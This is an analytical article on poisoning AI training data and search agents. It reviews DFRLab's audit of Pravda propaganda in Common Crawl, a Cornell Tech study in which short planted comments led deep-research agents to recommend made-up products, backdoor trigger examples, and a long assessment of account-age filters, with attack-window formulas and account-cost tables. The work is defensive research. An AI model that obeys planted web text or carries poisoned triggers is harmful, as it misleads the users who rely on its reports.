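The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. Its operators decide what appears on the sites, so the network isn't a publicly writable source. Account-age rules and dwell times wouldn't help against it, because the sites have no public accounts to check and no independent moderators who could act during the wait. However, it is one of the few large influence campaigns whose text has been counted in a public crawl.

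In April 2026, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, which compared the addresses of known Pravda articles with Common Crawl's index. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The Pravda network had made collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers to follow.

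DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised propaganda from several sources. This large Meta model had no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The testers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Not testable |
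| An RT article about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Pages captured without the article text | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through the same network | Captured with its text | Reproduced almost word for word |

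Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The audit therefore shows that Pravda's text is in a crawl that many developers use, but does not show that any model has trained on it. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" relies on the other material in the table.

When a model reproduces a long, specific passage, the text was very probably in its training data, but it may not have come from Common Crawl, since news sites and press-release services copy each other's text. A failure to reproduce a passage is harder to interpret, because models memorise only part of their training data, mostly text that appears many times. Llama could therefore have been trained on some Reliable Russian News pages without being able to reproduce them.

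A model can also memorise an article without adopting its claims. A model that can complete RT's article from its first sentence might still answer a question about biolabs accurately. DFRLab's completion test doesn't measure the propaganda's effect on a model's answers. To do that, a tester would ask the model neutral questions and compare its answers with those of a similar model trained without the propaganda.

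DFRLab seems too confident in expecting the Pravda articles to "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A monthly Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be only 0.002% of one release even if they all appeared in it. Graf and colleagues did shift small models' preferences with poison that made up a similar share of the tokens, but little of the effect survived fine-tuning.

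The prediction is more plausible for narrow subjects and for languages with little other text, where the same number of articles would make up a larger share of the training text. DFRLab raises the same concern about languages, though its count covers only Pravda's English site. It also cites the 250-document study as a reason for concern, but that study did not test whether propaganda changes the opinions expressed in a model's output.

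A corpus with nothing added after November 2024 could contain at most a few dozen of the English articles, while one with a cutoff a year later could contain up to about 40,000. The earlier cutoff would also exclude a year of legitimate news. Since the network's addresses are publicly known, a developer could block them instead and lose far less legitimate text, as long as the network didn't move to new addresses.

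### Thirteen words in a search result

A training cutoff does not affect what a model reads after its release. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied agents that run many web searches for a single question and then write a report with citations. They examined whether one short comment on a public page could get a made-up product or business into those reports.

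One study used 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites with user-written content, most often Reddit. Differently worded questions on the same subject often led to the same page. An attacker can therefore reach many users with a comment on a popular thread, without having to predict their exact questions.

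The researchers used software to intercept the search results on the way to the agent and add about 13 words to the extract from one chosen page, without posting anything online. The original extracts were about 25 words long, so the planted text made up roughly a third of what the agent saw from that page.

| Agent | Altered extract reached the agent | Report named the made-up item, when the extract reached the agent | Report named it, across all runs |
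| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The best-known result is in the middle column, and Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* reports it as 38% to 51%. That range excludes every run in which the agent never retrieved the chosen page. The last column, 22% to 37%, is a better estimate of how often the whole attack worked in the simulation.

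Agents that read whole pages were also vulnerable. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. The made-up item still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, but this test altered three pages per group of questions.

The simulation made the attack easier in two ways. The researchers chose their target pages from records of what each agent had retrieved, whereas an outsider would have to guess the pages from ordinary searches. Moderators also could not delete the planted text, and search engines did not have to index it first. But the researchers made the attack harder by putting the text at the end of each thread, where an agent is more likely to cut it off.

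Attacking commercial agents would have meant publishing false text on the live web, so the researchers only counted the agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research, so the risk may differ greatly between products.

Companies already seem to be trying something similar. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking community say sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there to reach AI chatbots. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* questions whether volunteer moderators can keep up. The Cornell Tech researchers later ran 460 questions about supplements through their simulation, and in 10% of cases one agent's reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

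The researchers also tried to detect the planted text by how predictable its wording was. This failed because the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter for clumsy writing would remove the genuine comments instead. Blocking eight large user-content sites stopped the attack on those sites and lowered one agent's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the researchers doubt that the score measures what people's first-hand experience adds to a report.

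A search tool could filter the pages it reads by account age and dwell time, although the study didn't test this. It would need the date of each comment, since an attacker can add a new comment to a thread that is years old. Such a filter would also hide recent information, which people often use live search to find.

Spam meant to influence chatbots' current answers through live search can also become training data. If a crawler copies the biohacking threads before moderators remove the sellers' posts, those posts may enter a corpus. Controls on training data therefore matter even when nobody is trying to poison a model.

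### Whether anyone has confirmed a backdoor

None of these events is a confirmed case of someone planting a triggered backdoor in a production model through public text. The 0din claim about DeepSeek R1 comes closest, but it lacks training records and a test that separates the repository's influence from an ordinary jailbreak. The route of the one Nepenthes page into FineWeb is documented, but the page has no trigger and no known effect on any model.

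A security researcher quoted in The Stack cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an earlier case of data poisoning. In 2016, users got Tay to produce racist abuse soon after its launch. But those users fed text to the chatbot directly, and the abuse was publicly visible and needed no hidden trigger.

Pim's attack would be easier to confirm, although few people other than Pim would think to type "marmalade lighthouse". If a new model answered that phrase with leek soup while offline, but did not answer "marmalade windmill" the same way, the response would be unlikely to be a coincidence. An investigator could then check whether the training corpus contained the forum posts and whether they were captured before training began.

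For that reason, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Research on real planted text is also very new. *Anti-AI in the Wild* says nobody had previously measured the output of the text and code tools that protesters use.

Developers can check more easily because they hold the training data, and they could report what they find in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. None of the accounts of these cases cites a 2026 system card, or any other developer statement, that confirms a backdoor of this kind. System cards may still discuss poisoning in general, and developers may have findings they have kept private.

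## What happened when wikis restricted new and anonymous contributors

A website can enforce a minimum account age itself by refusing posts from new accounts, which keeps planted text off the page so that no crawler can copy it. Wikipedia tested such a rule in 2017. Researchers have also measured the effects of a simpler rule on 136 smaller wikis, which began requiring contributors to have an account. Neither study looked for data poisoning, but both recorded how ordinary users and vandals respond when they have to register or wait.

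### Wikipedia's four-day rule

Wikipedia reserves some rights for accounts that have reached a minimum age and number of edits. According to its page on user access levels, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" automatically once it is more than four days old and has made ten edits. The higher "extended confirmed" level requires 30 days and 500 edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Turn autoconfirmed into a usergroup with autopromotion* mentions a stricter threshold of 90 days and 100 edits for people who connect through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

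From December 2005, English Wikipedia let only registered users create articles, but they could do so immediately after registering. In 2011 its volunteers voted to require autoconfirmed status. The Wikimedia Foundation declined to apply the rule then and agreed to test it only in 2017. The autoconfirmed article creation trial (ACTRIAL) ran from 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018. Users who were not yet autoconfirmed and tried to create an article saw a page that offered a practice area, a list of suggested tasks and a way to write a draft instead. They could still edit existing articles.

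In *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report*, Warncke-Wang, Kaldari and Horn compared the first two months of the trial with the same period in earlier years and with forecasts from past data. They had no control group because the rule applied to the whole site at once, so anything else that changed that autumn could have affected the results.

The share of new articles that were permanently deleted fell significantly, as did the share that failed an automated check for spam, vandalism and attack pages. Articles that passed the check were no better than before, which suggests that the rule removed the worst pages and did little else for quality. *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (Kudpung, 2018) reports that reviewers noticed a large increase in inappropriate new pages when the trial ended. That makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the earlier falls, although nobody seems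 to have measured the increase as carefully.

Accounts that met the threshold still created many bad articles. A companion page with the detailed results, *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, reports a 19.4% deletion rate for articles by autoconfirmed users, about what the forecast predicted.

New accounts registered at about the same rate under the rule, averaging 151,000 a month against 153,600 in the same months of 2016, and they were as active as before. Wikipedia's page on the autoconfirmed article creation trial records a prediction that the number of new accounts making a first edit could drop by as much as 25%, because a quarter of them started by creating a page, but no such drop occurred. The share of new accounts that edited in both their first and fifth weeks rose from 2.8% to 3.3%, though Warncke-Wang and colleagues doubt that the trial caused this.

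### Where the blocked articles went

Many newcomers instead wrote drafts, which volunteers review through a process called Articles for Creation. In the first two months, it received an average of 137 submissions a day, compared with an expected 53.9, and its backlog grew faster than in any earlier period in the data. Some of the junk also moved to the draft area, since deletions of advertisements and similar material there rose slightly. A dataset maker who included drafts would lose part of the rule's benefit.

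According to Warncke-Wang and colleagues, about 1.2% of the pages started in Wikipedia's draft area became articles. This isn't the acceptance rate for submitted drafts, because it also counts drafts that were never submitted. One editor objected on the talk page for the post-trial research report that the figure looked like the headline number.

Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker had earlier concluded in *Accept, decline, postpone* that review before publication makes newcomers less productive. infoDOCKET's *Research Report Looks at Wikipedia Article Creation Trends* (2014) summarises Wikimedia research suggesting that newcomers produced substantially fewer lasting articles after English Wikipedia began steering them towards drafts.

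The researchers found no significant fall in the encyclopedia's growth during ACTRIAL. This is a little surprising, because the kind of accounts the rule blocked had been creating an estimated 50 to 100 lasting articles a day. Growth had already begun to slow several months before the trial, which may have made a small further loss hard to detect.

Wikipedia's volunteers considered the drawbacks acceptable and voted 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent. It took effect again on 26 April 2018. TonyBallioni, who proposed the change in Wikipedia's request for comment on permanent implementation (2018), wrote that both review queues had reached sustainable levels, with only four drafts waiting 60 days or more. If so, the draft reviewers had caught up considerably since the first two months.

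### When 136 wikis began requiring accounts

In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. Most covered popular culture, such as video games and television shows. Wikia let people edit without an account by default, but a wiki's administrators could ask the company to require accounts. In 2012, Wikia staff gave the researchers a list of 181 wikis that had switched to requiring accounts. The researchers excluded those with too little activity or unsuitable records, which left 136.

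Each change was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that resembles an experiment closely enough for them to measure cause and effect. From one day to the next, the wikis went from letting anyone edit to requiring an account. Hill and Shaw searched a random tenth of the wikis and found no advance announcements, so most contributors probably had no chance to adjust beforehand. If nothing else changed at that moment, the new rule caused any sudden jump or drop in activity.

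They counted edits for eight weeks before and eight weeks after each change. A wiki may already have been growing or shrinking, so their model gave each one its own curved trend and looked for a break at the change:

log(expected weekly count) = *τ* × *R* + the wiki's own trend

Here *R* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and *τ* is the size of the break. For reverted edits, *τ* was −1.477, so the count fell to about 23% of what the trend predicted (e^−1.477 ≈ 0.23). The table shows results for what the researchers call a prototypical wiki.

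| Weekly measure | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% | −69% to −83% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% | −21% to −45% |
| Lasting text | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −30% to −56% |

The last measure multiplies the number of words in an edit by the number of later versions, up to seven, in which they survive, so a new paragraph that other editors keep counts for more than a corrected comma. The increase in new accounts is the least reliable result, because it was no longer statistically significant when Hill and Shaw excluded the largest wikis.

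The rule cut bad edits by a much larger percentage than good ones, but good edits were far more common. In the prototypical wiki, it prevented 34 bad edits and 208 good ones a week. Hill and Shaw describe this as seven good edits lost for each bad one prevented, but the ratio from their figures is about six. Seven is the ratio of all prevented edits, good and bad, to bad ones.

Even six may be too high, because the records omit pages that administrators deleted entirely, which included some of the worst contributions. A reversion also counts as a good edit unless someone undoes it, so up to about 34 of the 208 lost edits could be repairs that were no longer needed. But the loss of lasting text suggests that most of the damage was real.

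The rule didn't restrict people who already had accounts, but their unreverted edits also fell, by about 37%. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that edits by unregistered visitors, even poor ones, prompt regular members to improve a page. Something else happening at the same time could instead explain the drop, since administrators chose when to request the change and may have done so during an unusual period. The effects became slightly larger when the researchers excluded the administrators' own edits. This makes it less likely that administrators distorted the results by changing how much they edited, but it doesn't rule out a coincidence in timing.

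The effect also varied across wikis. Reverted edits fell in 102 wikis and rose in 33, while unreverted edits fell in 86 and rose in 50. The study had no control group, so Hill and Shaw don't claim that their results apply to wikis that never chose the rule.

A separate Wikimedia experiment supports the idea that asking people to register discourages useful work. *Value of IP Editing* reports that the software prompted unregistered editors to open an account before they edited but let them decline. Registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25%. It fell by 15% when the option to decline was easier to see.

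ACTRIAL had a much milder effect on newcomers than the Wikia registration requirement did, probably because it blocked much less. Newcomers under ACTRIAL could still edit existing articles or write drafts, while visitors to the Wikia wikis could not edit at all until they registered.

### What carries over to planted text

If planted edits had fallen by the same 77% as reverted edits, an attacker who wanted 250 texts on a wiki would have had to attempt about 1,100. That is the most favourable way to apply Hill and Shaw's result, and it probably overstates the protection. Many vandals act on impulse and give up when they see a login form, but a deliberate attacker such as Pim, who wants to spread his soup recipe, would register.

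The four-day wait for autoconfirmation is also a minor obstacle for an attacker who plans months ahead. Only about 10% of new accounts that made at least one edit became autoconfirmed within 30 days, so the threshold excludes most newcomers. But those that did took a median of four days, the shortest time the rule allows, so the ten-edit requirement usually added little or no delay for people who kept editing. An attacker like this would resemble those people more than the many who try Wikipedia once and leave.

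Both studies largely miss bad text that no editor noticed, as do the reversion records for Wikipedia's dumps. If Pim had hidden his recipe in a plausible article about a seaside café and nobody had removed it, Hill and Shaw's method would have counted it as a good edit. If it had survived seven later revisions, it would have earned the full score for lasting text. Warncke-Wang and colleagues say they don't know how far ACTRIAL discouraged disruptive contributors, even ordinary ones.

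Having an account is not a reliable sign of quality. According to research summarised by infoDOCKET, on the Wikipedias that let people create articles without an account, other editors kept those articles substantially more often than articles by newly registered users. A rule that trusts any account over none would therefore favour the group whose articles were kept less often.

The losses in these studies are a poor guide to what happens when a dataset maker filters a stored copy by account age. Hill and Shaw measured contributions that were lost because people never wrote them. A filter applied to the copy would not cause that loss, because contributors would never encounter it. It could still discard good text by newcomers, but the text would remain on the site, and a later dataset could include it under a different rule. Such a filter also wouldn't deter vandals or save moderators any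 work.

The figures are also a poor guide to forums. Reddit already requires an account, so the change that Hill and Shaw studied has no equivalent there. A minimum account age in a Reddit community would be closer to ACTRIAL, but ACTRIAL gave newcomers other ways to contribute, and a forum that rejects someone's first comment may not. Forum comments also get a different amount of review than encyclopedia articles, so junk might not fall and the number of newcomers might not hold steady.

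### Whether moderators use the time they save

A rule that stops only casual abuse might still help against a careful attacker, by giving moderators more time to look for him. Some people who worked through ACTRIAL thought it had this effect. Kudpung (2018) quotes the administrator MER-C, who said that the rule made paid spam stand out enough to detect from simple patterns of behaviour. This is one administrator's opinion, but it is plausible that the remaining abuse is easier to see when there is less junk around it.

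During the trial, volunteers also considerably reduced the backlog of new articles awaiting a check, which stood at more than 14,000 at the start. However, most of that reduction came from an organised drive between mid-December and January. The backlog had fallen in the first weeks, but by mid-November it was back to roughly its level of 1 October. Fewer incoming articles may have made the drive easier, though people could have organised one without the rule.

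Daily activity data give little sign that patrollers used the saved time to check more. Their actions fell in proportion to the number of new articles, so each article received about as many as before. The number of active patrollers fell by a smaller proportion, which left more people per article and perhaps more time for each check, but the logs don't record how carefully anyone read a page. Meanwhile, draft reviewers received more than twice as many submissions as expected.

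The Wikia results are consistent with this. Established members contributed about 38% less lasting text, even though they had less vandalism to clean up and could have spent the time writing. Hill and Shaw followed them for only eight weeks, so members may have adapted later. The drop in writing also doesn't prove that they were reading other people's edits less carefully.

Neither study measured whether moderators found more of the subtle abuse. Researchers could test this with hoaxes and covert advertising that were discovered years later, by comparing how long the text survived before and after a rule change. If it survived for less time after the change, a site's account rule would also make a dataset's minimum dwell time more effective.

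## Account-age filters on training data

A dataset builder can apply a minimum account age to posts that a site has already published. Unlike the site rules on Wikipedia and Wikia, this filter only affects which posts in a stored copy go into the training set.

One argument for using account records is that content filters often can't separate poisoned text from clean text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned training data and their clean counterparts through common filters. The share of text that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions. One widely used quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's faulty text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

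*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with contributed maths examples, 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless. Of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge, the best missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of poison a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. An account's registration date doesn't depend on how well its owner writes, so fluent poison is no more likely to pass a filter based on that date.

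### Matching posts to registration dates

The filter needs a table of posts and a table of accounts. For each post, the dataset builder looks up the author's registration date, subtracts it from the posting date and compares the result with the minimum account age. For example, a post made a week after its author registered fails a 90-day minimum.

Using the account's age on the day of the snapshot instead needs only one calculation per account, but it lets through posts written when the account was new. If a crawler copies the forum on 20 July, Pim's account is 140 days old and his posts pass, although he wrote them in the account's first week. The later the copy, the more such posts pass. If the forum stopped accepting new members 90 days before the copy, every post in it would pass.

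Edits create a similar loophole. MotherDuck's *StackOverflow Data* lists a creation date, an owner, a last edit date and a last editor for each post in the dump of Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange network's programming site. A builder who checks only the age of the owner's account would accept text that a day-old account had added to an answer from 2012. Checking the last editor as well helps, but text from an earlier edit can survive a later one, so a strict builder would check every version of the post.

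Account-age filters are hard to apply to almost any Wikipedia page, since one article can contain text from hundreds of accounts. Choosing the latest revision by an old enough account doesn't solve this, because that revision also includes text that newer accounts added earlier. The dataset builder would have to trace each passage to the edit that introduced it and cut the passages from young accounts, which can leave paragraphs that no longer make sense. Similarly, when a newcomer asks a question on a forum and an established member answers it, the filter removes the question and keeps the answer.

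The builder can also down-weight posts from young accounts instead of dropping them, for example by taking one in ten at random. This keeps some of the honest text, but an attacker can offset the sampling by posting ten times as much.

### Where the dates are available

| Source | Posting date | Registration date | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange dumps | Yes | Yes | Deleted accounts, and terms against training |
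| Wikimedia history files | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Many authors per article |
| GitHub | Yes, in its event records | Yes, by looking up each account | Authors can backdate their own code |
| Hacker News | Yes | Yes, by looking up each account | Deleted and edited comments |
| Reddit archives | Yes | Often missing | The first recorded post has to stand in |
| Ordinary crawled pages | Sometimes | Rarely | No table of accounts |

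The Stack Exchange dumps are technically the easiest to filter. Stack Exchange (2014) describes a quarterly release with separate files for posts and users, and ClickHouse lists further tables for votes, comments and each post's history. However, the data is incomplete because people can delete posts and accounts, as a Meta Stack Exchange discussion, *statistics on the questions answers user accounts removal*, points out. The builder therefore needs a policy for posts whose authors have deleted their accounts.

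Permission is a bigger obstacle. According to a copy of Stack Exchange's help page *data dumps*, anyone downloading a dump must first tick a box affirming that they don't intend to use it for training language models. The company also began putting watermarks or fabricated data in its dumps in June 2025, though apparently not in the December release, according to the uploader's note on the Internet Archive's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*. An account-age filter relies on the platform's own records, so it doesn't protect against text that the platform has made up.

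According to an old request on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's ordinary dumps left out the whole user table for privacy reasons, even though it holds harmless fields such as registration date and edit count. A separate set of history files supplies the missing dates. Community Data Science Collective's *activity schema* lists three for each editor in those files: the registration date, the date the site's log recorded the account's creation, and the date of the first edit. The registration date may be blank, according to Debian's copy of the help text for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. If one date is missing, a filter can use another.

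The records are also slightly inconsistent. Wikimedia's engineers counted the accounts opened in May 2026 using three internal tables and got between 246,238 and 249,822, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. This 1.5% difference would hardly affect a filter. But Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* explains that each monthly release rebuilds the history back to 2001, and an event today can change a record from ten years ago. Anyone who wants to repeat the filtering later must therefore note which release they used.

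Unregistered editors are harder to classify. Wikimedia now gives them temporary accounts and labels them as temporary in the history files. A filter that treated these as ordinary accounts would measure the age of an account the editor can replace at will.

GitHub and Hacker News (a discussion site popular with programmers) publish each account's creation date through a public API. The builder should take posting dates for code from GitHub's own records, because the date on each code change comes from the programmer's computer and the programmer can set it to anything. GHArchive, a public archive of GitHub activity, records when events happened but doesn't store the files, so the builder has to get the code elsewhere and match it to those records.

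Research archives of Reddit often lack account registration dates. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) includes each post's creation time, community and score, and identifiers that link posts by the same user. Its listed fields don't include registration dates, and its terms forbid linking posts back to identifiable accounts, so someone building a training set can't look the dates up. They could still limit the number of posts per user.

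A builder with a complete archive can measure an account's age from its first recorded post instead of its registration date. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that the data allow this, by scanning public dumps of Reddit comments for each author's first and last activity. The resulting filter is often stricter. An account that sat unused for three years before its first post looks new, so the filter catches some stockpiled accounts but also penalises people who read for years before they write.

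For most of the web, none of these methods works. Open comment forms have no accounts to check. Forums store registration dates, and Discourse, which makes forum software, publishes sample queries that administrators can use to export those dates and users' posts. But a crawler gets only what the page displays, so a developer who wants to filter Pim's forum by account age would probably have to get the data from its owner.

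### How long a new account has to wait

The attack-window calculation for Pim's posts also shows how much protection a given minimum age provides. Suppose that an attacker opens new accounts *L* days before a snapshot. With *A* and *D* again standing for the minimum account age and dwell time in days, the window is

window = max(0, *L* − *A* − *D*)

With invented values of *L* = 120, *A* = 90 and *D* = 14, the posting window is 16 days. The accounts become old enough on day 90, and anything they post after day 106 won't have been up for two weeks by day 120. Other minimum ages give these results.

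| Minimum account age (*A*) | Attack window when *L* = 120 and *D* = 14 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 106 days |
| 30 days | 76 days |
| 90 days | 16 days |
| 180 days | 0 days |

The zero in the last row applies only to this snapshot, because the same accounts could contribute to any snapshot taken more than 194 days after they opened. If a developer takes one snapshot a year and the attacker starts the day after one, *L* is about 364 and the window is 170 days, even with the 180-day rule. An age rule is therefore most useful against people who act on short notice, for example after reading that a new crawl is about to begin.

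A shorter window also doesn't limit how much the attacker can post. Waiting takes as long for one account as for a thousand, because accounts opened on the same day all reach the minimum age together. Waiting alone doesn't expose them to moderators either, since moderators have no reason to look at an account that has never posted.

### Accounts that are already old

The formula changes if the accounts existed before the attack began. For an account that is already *a* days old at the start, the window is

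window = max(0, *L* − max(0, *A* − *a*) − *D*)

A 40-day-old account would have a window of 56 days under the 90-day rule, because it has only 50 days left to wait. For any account that already meets the minimum, the age rule has no effect, so the window is *L* − *D*, or 106 days. Raising the minimum to five years would not affect someone with six-year-old accounts.

Aged accounts are on sale. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median price was $157 overall, $14 for Facebook accounts and $17 for X accounts. Sellers on underground markets stated whether accounts were aged and whether they already contained posts.

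Beluri and colleagues could see the profiles of 11,457 of the accounts. Over 70% of these were less than about three and a half years old. The paper gives the share created before 2020 as 30% in one place and under 25% in another, so roughly a quarter were about four years old or older. These older accounts would pass any minimum age that a dataset builder is likely to choose.

The trade seems to be growing, although listings are a poor measure of sales. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counts 25,404 listings on one marketplace where an earlier study had found 3,112 in 2019–2021. The newer paper identifies only 2,930 transactions there that used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment. The 1,590 with a disclosed price totaled $1.16 million, an average of about $730. Researchers can't count sales made in private.

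Neither study covers Reddit, GitHub or Stack Exchange, where prices could be quite different. Much of a social media account's value also comes from its followers, which someone planting training data doesn't need, so the cheaper accounts are probably a better guide to what that person would pay.

Attackers can also use stolen accounts, which keep their owners' registration dates and histories. Earlier research on Twitter, summarised by Beluri and colleagues, concluded that most accounts posting malicious links had probably been stolen.

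### Fake stars on GitHub

Evidence from GitHub shows how far account age separates fake activity from real. GitHub users can star a repository, much like "liking" a post on social media, and some vendors sell stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GHArchive's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and "lockstep" groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods.

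A study of GitHub found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Limiting the results to repositories with a clear burst of such stars left 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts. The method can't prove that any single case is fake, but 57% of a sample of these accounts were no longer on GitHub, compared with 3.5% of ordinary accounts.

About 32% of the accounts had only one day of activity, and an age rule based on first recorded activity would exclude nearly all of them. But the lockstep accounts had lifespans similar to those of ordinary users who star repositories. He and colleagues measured lifespan from an account's first recorded event to its last, which doesn't show how old the account was when it gave a particular star. Still, an operator who reuses accounts for months or years will end up with old ones without trying to.

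Some sellers charged as little as $0.12 a star and promised delivery within hours, which suggests they keep accounts ready. But a star takes only one click, and these accounts rarely commented or reported software problems. The price of a star is therefore a poor guide to the price of an old account that can post convincing text.

The study also includes a repository that began as an apparent machine-learning project and gained a link to malware six months later. A rule based on the repository's creation date would have classified it as well established. A minimum dwell time that restarted with each change would at least have delayed the new version.

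### The XZ Utils attack

The best-known example of someone patiently earning trust involves XZ Utils, a file-compression package found in most versions of Linux. An account named Jia Tan appeared on GitHub in 2021 and began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overworked maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

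In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a software backdoor, which gave the attacker secret access to some Linux systems and did not involve a language model. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later, after investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower.

By then, the account was about three years old and had a long record of real work. No practical minimum age would have excluded the release, and a rule based on reputation would probably have favoured it. A 14-day dwell time would also have let it through, but a 60-day one would have kept it out, because Freund found the problem within that period.

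The XZ case is evidence that some attackers will wait for years, but it doesn't show how many would do so to influence a training set. The XZ attackers needed a trusted position to reach a very valuable target, while someone with a soup recipe needs only permission to post on a forum. He et al. cite XZ as an example of increasingly sophisticated attacks, but found no sign that anyone had used fake stars for the same kind of deception.

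### What the filter costs honest contributors

An age rule removes newcomers' posts permanently, whereas a dwell time only delays them. Many people join a site because they have a problem, such as an error message they want to ask about on a programming forum. They post on the first day and may never return. Every later dataset that uses the rule will exclude the question, however helpful other readers found it.

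Account-age filters affect new subjects most. When a company releases a product, some early users will open accounts to discuss it, and their reports may be the only detailed ones. If the product's forum opened 60 days before the snapshot, a 90-day minimum excludes every post on it. A year later, the dataset would still lack posts from the forum's first three months. Language communities new to the internet would also lose more text than established ones, and they may already have too little.

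Before training, a dataset builder can measure how much text an account-age filter would remove by counting the words in each source that came from accounts younger than the proposed minimum. The amount would differ from site to site, so one minimum for the whole corpus makes little sense. A source with active moderators might not need an age rule, and the text removed from a poorly moderated source might be mostly spam.

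Exceptions can recover some of the text. The builder could admit a newcomer's post if several established users had replied to it or voted for it, which would keep the question about the error message. But an attacker with a few old accounts could use them to vouch for posts from new ones, so the exception would be only as reliable as the old accounts.

### Age compared with other account signals

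A builder could check things other than account age. Those checks also exclude some text from honest users, and an attacker can pass each of them, though some are harder to pass than others.

| Signal | What an attacker would need | Who loses out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account age at posting | Time, or an old account | Newcomers |
| Earlier contributions | A record of harmless posts | People who seldom write |
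| Reputation from votes | Votes from other accounts | People writing on obscure subjects |
| A cap on posts per account | More accounts | Prolific experts |

Requiring earlier contributions is stronger than requiring age alone because the account has to act in public, where moderators may notice it. The builder can also count only the contributions that lasted. Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* (2026) turns a wiki's history into a table with each edit's author, time and revert status, so a builder could require, say, 20 unreverted edits spread over six months. Many of the accounts in the fake-star study would fail this test, since 78% of them did almost nothing except star repositories, but another 15% also created repositories and uploaded code. An attacker could also have a language model write harmless filler at very little cost, or buy an account that already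 has a history.

Some developers already use votes to organise training data. According to vgel.me, the Stack Exchange text in LLaMA's training set was sorted by score. Votes reflect other people's judgement, which account age does not, but people can fake them, as the GitHub study shows. Like account age, reputation has to be measured at the time of posting. If the builder used the latest score, an account could post poison on its first day, earn a good reputation over the next year and pass the filter.

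A cap limits how many posts from one account can enter the dataset. It is the only one of these controls that directly raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. To get *T* documents into the corpus under a cap of *c*, an attacker needs at least *T*/*c* accounts, rounded up. With *T* = 250 and *c* = 5, that is 50 accounts.

The median prices Beluri and colleagues found give a rough idea of what this would cost, if similar accounts were available on the site in question.

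| Cap per account | Accounts for 250 documents | Cost at $17 each | Cost at $157 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | $17 | $157 |
| 25 | 10 | $170 | $1,570 |
| 5 | 50 | $850 | $7,850 |
| 1 | 250 | $4,250 | $39,250 |

An age rule alone adds only the price of one old account to the attack, but if there is also a cap on documents per account, the added price rises with the number of documents. A company or a government could afford even the highest cost in the table, which was calculated on the assumption that moderators remove nothing. But running 250 accounts unnoticed is harder than running one, and that difficulty may deter an attacker more than the money does.

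Groups of accounts can also be detected by their coordinated activity. A method developed by He and colleagues looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least half the accounts within 30 days. In a test on a known malware campaign, it found 76% of the accounts involved. A dataset builder could look for accounts that repeatedly post in the same threads at about the same time. This check would work on accounts of any age, but it could miss smaller or slower groups.

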